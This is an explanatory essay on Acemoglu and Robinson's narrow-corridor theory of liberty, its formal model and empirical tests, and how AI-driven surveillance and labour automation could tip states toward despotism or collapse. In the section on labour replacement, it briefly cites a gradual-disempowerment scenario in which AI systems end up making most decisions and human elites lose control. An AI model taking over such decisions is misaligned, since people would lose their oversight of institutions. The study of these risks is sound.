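# Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor and the political effects of AI

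## How liberty depends on a balance between state and society

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and University of Chicago political scientist James Robinson ask why some countries have free citizens when most countries, for most of history, have not. They argue that liberty lasts only where the state can enforce laws and society is organised enough to control the people who run the state. If either side gets far ahead of the other, liberty disappears. They base this theory on historical cases such as the medieval Swiss cantons and the tax collectors of Prussia. The two shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with Simon Johnson, partly for this line of research. Writers on AI have taken up the theory because AI could change what states can monitor, how much leverage workers have and how much power private companies hold.

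### Four kinds of state

The book's definition of liberty, according to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, starts with "people being free from violence, intimidation, and other demeaning acts". It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of dominance. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a 2018 talk at the World Bank, Acemoglu and Robinson quote his description of being dominated, which is to "live at the mercy of another". On this view, a servant with a kind master is unfree because the kindness can stop at any time. Husbands, clan elders and landlords can dominate people just as officials can, so a country without a working state is not automatically free.

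Acemoglu and Robinson name their four types of state after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century term for the state. China has a Despotic Leviathan, which dominates a weak society. They trace this back to Shang Yang, a minister and theorist of the fourth century BC, who wrote that "when the people are weak, the state is strong". In an interview with Spencer for *Prospect* magazine, Robinson gave Lebanon as an example of an Absent Leviathan, which is too weak to keep order or provide services. Colombia has a Paper Leviathan, with a constitution and formal institutions but little capacity to govern, although its officials can still treat citizens despotically. The United Kingdom has a Shackled Leviathan, a capable state that an organised society holds to account.

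In getAbstract's interview *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, Acemoglu disagrees with Hobbes that life without a state would be a war of everyone against everyone. He points out that most small stateless societies are fairly peaceful because their customs contain disputes. But the same customs fix what people owe each other and who ranks above whom, and they are very hard to break. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the cage of norms. One of their cases is the Tiv of Nigeria. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan reported in 1958 that the Tiv used witchcraft accusations to curb men who had become too powerful. This protected them from would-be despots but also stopped anyone from building a state. Robinson told Spencer that caste was the cage in India. The country had ancient assemblies, as western Europe did, but caste kept its state and society from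 developing together as Europe's did.

In a country with a Shackled Leviathan, the balance between state and society keeps shifting. Voters ask the state for new things, officials gain powers to supply them, and citizens have to organise better to watch the officials. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. They find it in Britain between 1758 and 1833, a period that the historian Charles Tilly studied. As the state expanded, protest moved from local grievances to national campaigns, which associations and clubs often organised. The race can also go wrong, and *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, Liberal Currents' review of the book, describes one way this happens. Citizens who distrust the state give it less money and authority, it does its job worse, and the failure confirms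 their distrust.

On a graph with society's power along the bottom and the state's power up the side, the Shackled Leviathans occupy a diagonal band, the narrow corridor, that widens as it moves away from the corner where both are weak. According to Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, it widens because liberty becomes easier to sustain once both sides are strong. A well-organised society can recover if the government's power somewhat outgrows its own for a few years, whereas a barely organised one may not. The width also varies by country. Acemoglu told getAbstract that the corridor is narrow where the economy relies on coercion, and that an economy built on skills and specialisation may widen it.

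### The formal model

In the book the corridor is a drawing. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, derive something like it from a game between two players, an elite that controls the state and the society that it governs. State capacity $s$ and society's capacity $x$ each lie between 0 and 1. The elite wins a contest between them if

$$s \ge x + \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is a random shock that stands for luck. The winner takes the economy's whole income. The shock has a density $h$, a curve that is symmetric and highest at zero, so small shocks are more common than large ones.

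Each player's incentive to invest depends on how much a little extra capacity raises its chance of winning. That amount is $h(x-s)$, which is the same for both players because the curve is symmetric. It is highest when the two are level, because a little extra capacity is then most likely to decide the contest, so close rivals invest most. When one is far ahead, only an unusually large shock could change the result, so neither has much reason to build more.

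Each player invests up to the point where $h(x-s)$ equals the marginal cost of investing. Below a threshold $\gamma$ that cost has an extra term: a society with capacity $x < \gamma_x$ pays an additional $\gamma_x - x$ per unit, and the same goes for a state below $\gamma_s$. The reasoning is that starting is the expensive part. Britain had to train, pay and station excise officers around the country before its excise tax worked at all, and after that more revenue was cheaper to raise. Capacity also decays at a rate $\delta$ if nobody maintains it. Together these assumptions give two equations for the speed at which each capacity changes:

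$$\dot{x} = \max\{(c_x')^{-1}(h(x-s) - \max\{\gamma_x - x,\ 0\});\ 0\} - \delta$$

$$\dot{s} = \max\{(c_s')^{-1}(h(s-x) - \max\{\gamma_s - s,\ 0\});\ 0\} - \delta$$

In these equations, each player invests until the marginal cost equals the benefit $h$ minus any penalty for being below the threshold. The inverse of the marginal cost function, $(c')^{-1}$, converts that net benefit into an amount of investment, which cannot be negative. Subtracting the decay gives the net growth or decline.

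Acemoglu and Robinson prove that three outcomes are stable, meaning that a country slightly off one of them drifts back to it. In the inclusive outcome, the model's name for the Shackled Leviathan, $x = s = 1$. In the despotic outcome, $x = 0$ and $s$ settles between $\gamma_s$ and 1. In the weak outcome, which corresponds to the Absent Leviathan, $s = 0$ and $x$ settles between $\gamma_x$ and 1. The Paper Leviathan has no counterpart in the model. The outcome a country reaches depends on where it starts.

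The despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one. A ruler whose subjects cannot organise already wins nearly every contest with them, so a bigger bureaucracy is not worth the expense. An elite that faces a strong society has to keep building state capacity to compete with it.

The following numerical example is this reference's own, and its values describe no real country. Let the shock be normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, let capacity decay at $\delta = 0.1$, and let $\gamma = 0.3$ for both players. Investing an amount $i$ has a marginal cost of $0.30 + i$ for the state and $0.31 + i$ for society. To maintain its capacity, a player must invest 0.1, which brings the marginal cost to 0.40 for the state and 0.41 for society. When the two have equal capacity, $h$ is about 1.00, far above either cost, so both grow until they reach the ceiling. If society has no capacity,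 the state stops growing where $h(s) = 0.40$, at $s \approx 0.54$. Society stays at zero because its first unit would cost 0.61 and bring a benefit of only 0.40.

| Outcome | Society's capacity $x$ | State capacity $s$ | Elite's chance of winning a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Despotic | 0 | 0.54 | 91% |
| Weak | 0.53 | 0 | 9% |

Above its threshold, society's capacity grows only while the gap between state and society is below about 0.53. Below the threshold, the gap must be smaller, and at $x = 0.1$ the state can be no more than about 0.40 ahead. The corridor in this example therefore widens as society's capacity grows, but it stops widening once that capacity passes 0.3.

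Oddly, the last column of the table shows that the elite with the most capable state wins only half its contests. Because these contests are winner-take-all, an inclusive country in the model is one where each side has an even chance of losing everything. No variable in the equations represents liberty. The claim that balance makes people free rests on the history in the book, and the model adds a reason why balance can last.

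It also shows how the same shock can help one country and harm another. In the example, a country that starts with social capacity $x = 0.35$ and state capacity $s = 0.80$ has a gap of 0.45, and both capacities climb to 1. If a war first pushes the state up to 0.92, the gap becomes 0.57, society starts to shrink, and the state eventually falls to 0.54 instead of reaching 1.

Acemoglu and Robinson think that something like this happened in early modern Europe. The Swiss cantons, which had assemblies and a habit of swearing pacts, united against the Habsburgs and built a state that they could control. Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, wanted a better army and had to negotiate taxes with representative bodies called the Estates. A deal in 1653 gave him 530,000 thalers over six years and, more importantly, let him collect the money himself. By 1659 he had broken the Estates'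 resistance, and they had retreated to local issues. In Montenegro, even constant war with the Ottomans did not produce a state. The clans revolted against a tax in 1853, and a clansman assassinated Prince Danilo in 1860.

Acemoglu and Robinson compare tax revenue in 1860 as evidence that inclusive states end up more capable. They put it at about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. The Swiss figure is shaky because the historical data cover only the central government, whose taxes came to 1.8%. The rest is an estimate of cantonal taxes based on the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018.

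The model produces three different outcomes only if the players care mostly about the near future. If they are patient enough, the despotic and weak outcomes disappear and every country ends up inclusive, because even a society dominated by the state would accept a period of heavy investment in its own strength to get over its threshold. This result fits poorly with the book's view that liberty is rare and fragile.

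### Attempts to measure the corridor

Economists have tested the theory against data, and the results are mostly unfavourable. Murphy and O'Reilly (2023), in *The Expansive Corridor*, asked whether a balance between state and society predicts later improvement in both, and found "very little evidence" for the theory. Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), in *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, used similar measures to follow 48 countries from 1855 to 2015. With few exceptions, the countries improved on both measures, whether inside the corridor or outside it. Countries inside the corridor but weak on both measures moved up to its better parts in about 10% of ten-year steps. The figure was 16% for countries above the corridor, where the state was too strong for society, and 9% for countries below it.

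These tests may be somewhat unfair. As Hanioğlu and Yücel explain, the measure of state capacity in both papers includes an index of the rule of law, and a despotic state will score badly on that however capable it is. The measure therefore mixes the state's power with society's control over it, which are separate in the theory.

In July 2026, Songhori tried a cheaper method, using language models to do the scoring at a total cost of about $15. Four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, scored twelve countries decade by decade up to 2020. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state or society. It then scored each from 0 to 10 against a fixed rubric, with access to its earlier scores.

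Most countries landed roughly where the book puts them. China and Iran came out with strong states and weak societies, while the United Kingdom, France, the United States and India came out inside the corridor. Zambia was an exception. Songhori had expected a Paper Leviathan, but the models put it in the corridor, at about 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state, because of its multiparty politics and peaceful transfers of power since 1991. Some other placements are less clear than they appear. Songhori classed Lebanon as a Paper Leviathan, whereas Robinson calls it an Absent Leviathan, and the graph can't distinguish the two types because both have weak states. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, supposedly an Absent Leviathan, scored about 3.2 on both axes. This puts it on the diagonal, and Songhori counts countries near the diagonal as being in the corridor.

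Songhori checked the scores of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, against V-Dem, a large database of experts' ratings of political institutions. The comparison used rank correlations, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. For society's power, the correlation was 0.89 in China and −0.10 in the United States. The American figure means little because V-Dem's ratings of civil society there are high throughout and barely vary.

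Comparing changes from one period to the next is a harder test, because any two series that rise over time will correlate. Songhori describes the correlations for changes in state power as near zero for most countries, but they range from −0.33 in Lebanon to 0.79 in Somalia, and only four of the twelve are within 0.15 of zero. The two sets of scores disagree partly because the V-Dem measure used here is the state's authority over its territory, which hardly changes once a state is established, while the models were scoring a broader kind of power.

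Even the good correlations prove little, because V-Dem is almost certainly in the models' training data. Songhori admits this and claims only that the scores are consistent with expert opinion, not that they are accurate. The same problem applies to *The Narrow Corridor*. The scoring prompt names the book, and a sample answer about Britain in the 1830s includes the remark that Acemoglu and Robinson place the period inside the corridor. A model's score that puts Britain inside the corridor may therefore just repeat the book's judgment.

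### Endless growth and invisible edges

In a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Pierre Lemieux objects that a "shackled" state keeps growing. Each new task the state takes on requires more control by society, and then the state takes on more tasks. Lemieux argues that this process would end absurdly, with a state that has total power over a society that has total power to resist it. Liberty must be lost at some point before then, and the book offers no way to tell when.

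In the 2022 model, capacity has a ceiling. Once the state and society reach it, each only replaces the capacity that decays, so the race continues without either side growing. Both can logically be at the ceiling at once. For example, the same country could have a tax office that can trace every income and a union movement that can call every worker out on strike. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume the ceiling and do not say how much taxation or surveillance it would allow.

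Acemoglu and Robinson's better reply is the example of Sweden. Friedrich Hayek warned in the 1940s that the growing welfare state was a road to serfdom. Sweden had already begun building a welfare state after workers and farmers formed a coalition in the 1930s, and serfdom did not follow. Acemoglu and Robinson credit the coalition, which increased both the state's capacity and society's control over it. They add that Sweden redistributed income partly by altering wages in the labour market, which left officials with less to administer and made them easier to control. Lemieux is unimpressed, and points out in the Cato Institute review that people in Stockholm wait eight to ten years for a legal rental flat. That is bad housing policy, but it isn't despotism. Lemieux's question about where the state's growth should stop is still fair. Answering "when society can no longer keep up" doesn't help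 much unless somebody can measure when that happens.

Lemieux also objects that "society" is not a person and cannot want anything. Other reviewers partly agree. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, wants the categories of state and society broken down and says Acemoglu and Robinson should address counterexamples. A review in Liberal Currents argues that countries often fall out of the corridor because factions within society fight over the state, as they did in Weimar Germany. A model that treats society as one player cannot represent these fights, or a company powerful enough to be a third player.

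Another complaint is that Acemoglu and Robinson identify the corridor's edges only after the fact, by inferring whether a country was inside from whether it kept its liberty. Songhori's treatment of Zambia shows how easily this kind of reasoning happens. When the country appeared in what seemed the wrong place, Songhori looked at its recent history and judged the new placement defensible.

The best reply to the charge that the theory is untestable is that the 2022 model makes predictions that could fail. Among countries with equally organised societies, those that begin with a middling state should end with the most capable one. The longer a country has been despotic, the harder it should be to enter the corridor, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that China will drift into democracy as it modernises. And if the same shock strengthens the state in two countries with equally strong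 societies, the country whose state was already stronger should be more likely to turn despotic. But anyone who defends the theory as testable also has to count the poor result Murphy and O'Reilly got when they tested it. The predictions also only compare countries, and don't locate the corridor's edge for any one of them. That would require country-specific values of $h$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, which Acemoglu and Robinson don't estimate.

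## How AI could make the state too strong or too weak

A government can regulate only what it can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word legibility for how far a state can see and record what people do, and governments have increased it with birth registers and financial reporting rules. But watching people takes a lot of labour. A city may own thousands of cameras, yet police usually look at the footage only after somebody reports a crime. An AI model could analyse every feed continuously. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect this to increase surveillance in two ways: officials will enforce existing rules more strictly, and they will monitor things that used to be too expensive to check. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.)

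Bullock and colleagues call the extreme case "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes even minor breaches every time. Their example is the US road safety regulator's 2022 recall of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software for letting cars roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and the law lets traffic officers decide when it matters. When software does it, the regulator can see every instance. The same strictness would feel draconian if the state applied it to people, and it could keep old laws from changing. They also see a possible benefit, since strict enforcement would expose bad laws that people tolerate only because officers are lenient.

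Citizens could also use AI to set up financial structures too complex for an auditor to follow, or to invent convincing false identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any agency can track. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", which is close to the Red Queen effect.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct evidence on the despotic side comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with about three million government purchasing contracts. They asked whether local police buy facial-recognition AI after unrest, and whether these purchases reduce later unrest.

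When unrest in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. A third factor, such as a local boom, might drive both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues made a second estimate using only the variation in unrest that they could predict from local weather and unrest elsewhere in China. This estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

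It is harder to show that the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. To address this, Beraja and colleagues compared places whose police had already bought a lot of AI with places whose police had bought little, at times when the weather favoured unrest. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut that effect by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of competent local government. The one-quarter figure is somewhat uncertain, because it is significant only at the 10% level in the baseline estimate.

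The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers. These findings complicate the formal model, in which a despotic ruler eventually stops building capacity. In China, even scattered unrest gave officials a reason to keep buying, and their purchases paid for better technology.

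Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models made it easy to read and summarise what people write. China already had a Despotic Leviathan, so the study can show that AI helps such a state keep control, but not that AI would push a free country out of the corridor.

### Hammond's X-ray glasses

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with two others, had earlier argued that AI was more likely to weaken the American government than to make it despotic. In the first of the three essays in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he asks what would happen if everyone suddenly had cheap glasses that could see through walls and clothes. People could adapt their culture and stop minding nudity, or they could protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the government could ban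 the glasses and set up an inspectorate to check everybody's eyewear. Hammond rules out a voluntary agreement not to use them, because each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do.

Hammond says that the glasses are "barely a metaphor" for AI, which can already work out the position of people in a room from the way their bodies disturb a WiFi signal. He expects the response to resemble what happened with airport security, which was almost invisible in the United States before 2001. After attacks by a few terrorists, the rules changed for every traveller and stayed changed after the fear had faded. Hammond thinks the country overreacted. By one estimate, fear of flying led to about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. If AI lets a few people do serious damage anywhere, he expects more shared spaces to work like airports, each of them "a surveillance state in miniature".

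The second part of *AI and Leviathan* discusses the size of government. Hammond borrows the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A company does work in-house when outside contractors are too hard to monitor, and Hammond thinks governments grow or shrink for similar reasons. If AI changes the cost of monitoring, it should change what governments do.

His evidence is a study by Mastrorocco and Teso of the US federal government in the nineteenth century. He quotes an earlier draft, which used the spread of both railways and the telegraph. The final version, *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (2026), uses only railways. Mastrorocco and Teso used personnel records from 1817 to 1905 to find where federal employees worked, and calculated travel times from Washington to each county. Railways also made counties richer, so the researchers compared counties with similar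 local railway building and similar access to markets but different changes in travel time to the capital. Shorter journeys made a county more likely to have a federal presence. If travel times had never fallen, the share of counties with one would have been 14.5 percentage points lower by 1900. The effect came mainly from tax bureaus, where corruption was a particular risk. Faster travel also reduced staff turnover and made people in the same office less likely to share a surname, which suggests that politicians relied less on friends and relatives.

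This supports Hammond's claim that monitoring costs affect the size of the state. But railways helped Washington monitor and control its own tax collectors, not citizens, and the study does not measure whether ordinary Americans became less free. Easier monitoring of officials could even help society if voters and courts had access to it.

Hammond himself doubts that AI will make the American state larger. The constitution limits what the government may monitor, so he expects the most intrusive monitoring to move to private organisations. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly from a person's face, the Fifth Amendment would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves. US law also bars employers from forcing staff to take lie detector tests, but that ban would be unenforceable if a secret video were enough. Private companies also adopt AI faster than government does, so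 Hammond predicts a net weakening of liberal governments. He expects China to avoid this because it controls the technology more tightly. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules that would require security reviews for chatbots and ban content that "subverts state power".

### The default path

The third part of *AI and Leviathan* describes a scenario in which the US government barely changes and private technology takes over many public functions. Hammond uses taxis as a small-scale example. City commissions used to license drivers and set standards, but Uber and its rivals replaced much of that system with ratings and software. By his figures, the taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. In his scenario, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s, so businesses take their disputes to private AI arbitrators. Tax advisers use AI to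 make returns too complicated to audit, and neighbourhoods buy drones and run their own facial recognition. By the 2040s the United States is close to a failed state, with some orderly areas that work like company towns.

Hammond forecast that between 2024 and 2027 companies would use language models to automate office work and regulatory compliance. As of December 2026, this has largely happened. He also forecast that cyberattacks and the value of AI would set off a global rush to nationalise computing and telecoms infrastructure. With a year of the period left, this has not happened, at least in the United States, where private companies still own the largest AI data centres. He also expected most online content to be synthetic, and AI malware to remind experts of the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. He set no threshold for either forecast, so both are hard to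 score.

Hammond's assumption that government would stand still matters more for the corridor. He gave some support for it in *The Narrow Path*, a June 2025 interview from the Center for Humane Technology. He said that most congressional offices he talked to used ChatGPT in breach of their own guidelines, and that staff at the US health department struggled to share files because they used different systems. But Bullock and colleagues count more than 1,000 uses of AI in a federal inventory that began in 2023. The government is adopting AI, though most of these uses support officials' decisions rather than replace them.

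Hammond promised a fourth essay about a "constrained AI Leviathan" that would avoid both despotism and collapse, but it does not seem to have appeared. TechFreedom's podcast about the series, *AI and State Capacity*, links only to the first three essays. The 2025 paper is the closest thing to the promised fourth essay.

### Decisions, agencies and elections

Bullock and colleagues divide the effects of AGI on government into three levels, the lowest of which is the individual decision. The US tax authority often audits low earners who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its basic software to process. A more capable system could consider someone's circumstances and also audit the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI system for a bad decision, and if many agencies use the same underlying model, they may all make the same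 mistake.

At the level of the agency, Bullock and colleagues describe a long shift from officials who meet the public and use their judgement to systems in which software decides most cases. AGI could extend this shift to work that now needs a lot of discretion. Their main worry is that control would be centralised in very few people. This is probably the most serious danger for the corridor. An official who thinks an order is illegal can refuse it, leak it or carry it out slowly. If software does the work, a ruler needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

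Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that the government could consult on far more questions than people have time to vote on. This could make officials more responsive. It would also give whoever controls the twins a way to manufacture consent, and people might lose the habit of taking part in politics themselves.

Bullock and colleagues propose safeguards that include privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing encrypted data without revealing it, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions. They also want people to keep real authority in agencies that use AI, and governments to test new arrangements locally before adopting them widely. These ideas are sensible, but a government would have to impose most of them on itself. The main exception is privacy technology, which citizens could use against the state's wishes,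 though Bullock and colleagues would allow "authorized privacy piercing" in defined circumstances. They say much less about how society would force a reluctant government to accept these safeguards.

### Adding AI to the example

In the numerical example from the previous section, AI could push the state too far ahead of society, as the war did. Suppose two countries both have state capacity of 0.6, while society's capacity is 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Without AI, both are heading for the inclusive outcome. If AI suddenly adds 0.4 to state capacity in each, the gap between state and society becomes 0.5 in the first country and 0.6 in the second. Society's capacity can keep growing only if the gap stays below about 0.53, so the first country recovers and the second slides into despotism. The table adds three variations.

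| Society's capacity at the start | State capacity at the start | Who gains 0.4 from AI | Gap afterwards | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | State | 0.5 | Inclusive |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | State | 0.6 | Despotic |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | State, spread over one period | 0.42 at its widest | Inclusive |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Both | 0.2 | Inclusive |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Society | 0.6 | Weak |

In the despotic case, state capacity again falls to 0.54, below its level before AI, because AI in the model decays like any other neglected capacity. That assumption may be wrong, since software can be cheaper to run than the police officers it replaces. If AI also cut the state's basic cost of investing from 0.30 to 0.20, the despotic state would settle at about 0.62.

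### Ceilings, speed and who gets AI first

The example depends on the rule that neither capacity can exceed 1. Society's costs are 0.01 higher than the state's, so the state pulls ahead by 0.01 per period while both are growing. Society catches up once the state reaches the ceiling. Without a ceiling, two sides that start level drift apart until, after about 53 periods, the gap passes 0.53 and society begins to shrink. If society had the lower costs, the state would fall behind instead. The inclusive outcome is therefore stable in the example only because growth stops. That assumption fits poorly with a technology that keeps improving. If growth continues, a small but lasting cost advantage from AI is more dangerous than a single large jump.

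The speed of the state's gains is a separate problem. In the third row of the table, the state gains the same 0.4 as in the second, but over one period, the time in which neglected capacity falls by 0.1. This gives society time to grow, and the country stays free. The Red Queen effect worked in the past partly because states took decades to build bureaucracies, and citizens could form unions and parties in the meantime. A government could install new AI software across its agencies much faster. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar point in an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi. She says existing checks and balances evolved "to work at human speeds", and a leader with a vast AI workforce might get around them.

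AI could also speed up society's response by helping campaigners find evidence or journalists search public records. But citizens still have to agree on what they want and take risks together, and a state that moves first can make organising illegal. The model leaves out these obstacles, since its society can always invest if the benefit is high enough and no ruler can forbid it.

If AI can produce either a despotic state or an absent one, almost any outcome would seem to confirm the theory. Bullock and colleagues partly avoid this problem by saying that AI weakens the state if it spreads faster among citizens and private groups than within government, and can strengthen the state if government adopts it faster. Researchers could check this by comparing adoption in different countries. Their claim also fits Hammond's contrast between China and the United States.

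But different parts of a government may adopt AI at different speeds. Police and intelligence agencies could buy surveillance systems while courts and regulators are overwhelmed by AI-written paperwork. Hammond predicted weaker liberal governments in 2023, and in the 2025 interview he said some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable. Both could be true of the same country. A state that watches its citizens closely but can't settle their lawsuits or inspect their food would resemble a Paper Leviathan.

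## What happens to citizens' power if AI replaces their labour

Even without a surveillance system, a government could gain power over its citizens if it stopped needing them. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and rulers have often granted rights or benefits to keep their cooperation. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work instead, a refusal does the ruler little harm, and the ruler has less reason to make concessions.

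*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Dictators depend on people too. According to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end of the regime, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants.

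But a ruler's need for labour gives workers power only if they can withhold their labour, which usually takes organisation and some legal protection. Feudal lords depended on peasants but forced them to work. So the argument applies best to countries already in the corridor, where workers have leverage to lose.

### Three versions of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other works without anyone intending it. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages does better when its people are healthy and employed. They think the second may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. AI could remove it without anyone planning to. Companies would replace staff because their competitors had,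 and governments would automate to save money or keep up with rival states. In their worst case, AI systems end up making most decisions, and even human elites are no longer in charge.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. They argue that governments pay for schools and courts largely because productive citizens bring in more tax, and that companies pay good salaries because they need the staff. A government or company that earns its money from AI has no such reason. To the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine reply that this demand may well survive, but the incentive to fund schools will not. They suggest that a warning sign of the curse would be a government relying on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway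 and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes of all kinds made up 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier argument that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states to prevent riots and strikes. AI could make unrest less damaging to elites, and it could make unrest rarer through surveillance and through virtual worlds absorbing enough to keep people at home. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

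The three versions disagree about the state's finances. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, expect taxes on AI to make the government rich and therefore independent of its citizens. Carvalho worries that there may be little left to tax. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would then grow the family's food and clean its house. Since the family would sell nothing and employ nobody, the government would collect no sales tax, payroll tax or tax on profits. The family would need other people even less than a feudal lord did, since he still needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a government rich from AI taxes could become a Despotic Leviathan, while Carvalho's version could produce an Absent Leviathan surrounded by private estates.

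### What the corridor model supports

The corridor model gives limited support to the argument that citizens lose power when AI replaces their labour. In the basic version, Acemoglu and Robinson fix the economy's total output at 1, so it makes no difference whether citizens work. Citizens matter only through their capacity to contest power, which can include voting, protests, strikes or even violence. In this model, AI that replaces workers must therefore weaken them by making this capacity harder to build. That is plausible, because strikes are an easy way to apply pressure when the employer starts losing money at once. If the machines keep running, people need other methods, and they have to organise without a workplace where they meet every day.

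In the numerical example from the first section, suppose that AI raises society's marginal cost of investing from $0.31 + i$ to $0.45 + i$. The marginal cost of maintaining society's capacity then rises from 0.41 to 0.55, and the largest gap from which society can recover falls from about 0.53 to 0.44. In the previous section, one country stayed free after AI raised its state's capacity to 1 while its society's capacity was 0.5. With the higher cost, that gap of 0.5 is too wide, and the country slides into despotism.

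A country where both capacities are already at 1 would stay there unless society's cost rose to about $0.90 + i$. This again depends on the ceiling. Without it, the state would pull ahead by 0.15 per period instead of 0.01, and a state and society that started level would pass the critical gap after about three periods instead of 53.

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson let total output $Y$ vary with the two capacities. Society's benefit from a little more capacity then becomes

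$$h(x-s)\,Y + H(x-s)\,\phi_x,$$

where $H(x-s)$ is society's chance of winning a contest and $\phi_x$ is the amount that its capacity adds to output. The first term is the value of a better chance at the prize. The second is society's expected share of the extra output that its own cooperation produces.

If AI made this cooperation economically useless, $\phi_x$ would fall to zero. The loss would be small for a society that is already behind. In the country with the gap of 0.5, society wins only about 11% of contests, so if $\phi_x$ had been 0.2, it would lose a benefit of about 0.02, compared with 0.46 from the first term when output is 1.

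AI should also raise total output, which gives both sides more to fight over. The table shows how higher output changes the example if neither side's capacity affects output.

| Change from the original example | Largest gap from which society recovers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Society's cost rises to $0.45 + i$ | 0.44 |
| Total output doubles | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.64 |

With these numbers, doubling output more than offsets the higher cost of organising, so an AI boom could widen the corridor in the model. This result is hard to believe as it stands, because nobody in the model can run out of money. People who have lost their wages might badly want a share of AI's output but be unable to pay for lawyers, campaigns or union staff.

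### What happened in oil states

Oil provides a rough test of the model's claim about output, since it can make a country richer without making its government depend on citizens' work. Political scientists call a government that gets most of its income this way a rentier state. The model implies that oil should help society as much as the state, while the theory of the resource curse predicts the opposite.

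Evidence on whether oil wealth makes states less democratic is mixed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most of the states examined became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more authoritarian. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, rather than comparing oil-rich countries with others. Such comparisons can mislead, since a badly governed country may depend on oil only because its other industries failed.

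Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the relationship changed in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to capture oil profits that had gone to foreign companies. After that, they found, oil did make a transition to democracy less likely. If they are right, a windfall harms democracy when the ruler collects it, so it matters whether AI's profits go to governments, companies or the public.

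Rulers who don't need their citizens' labour may still treat them well. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, think that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones.

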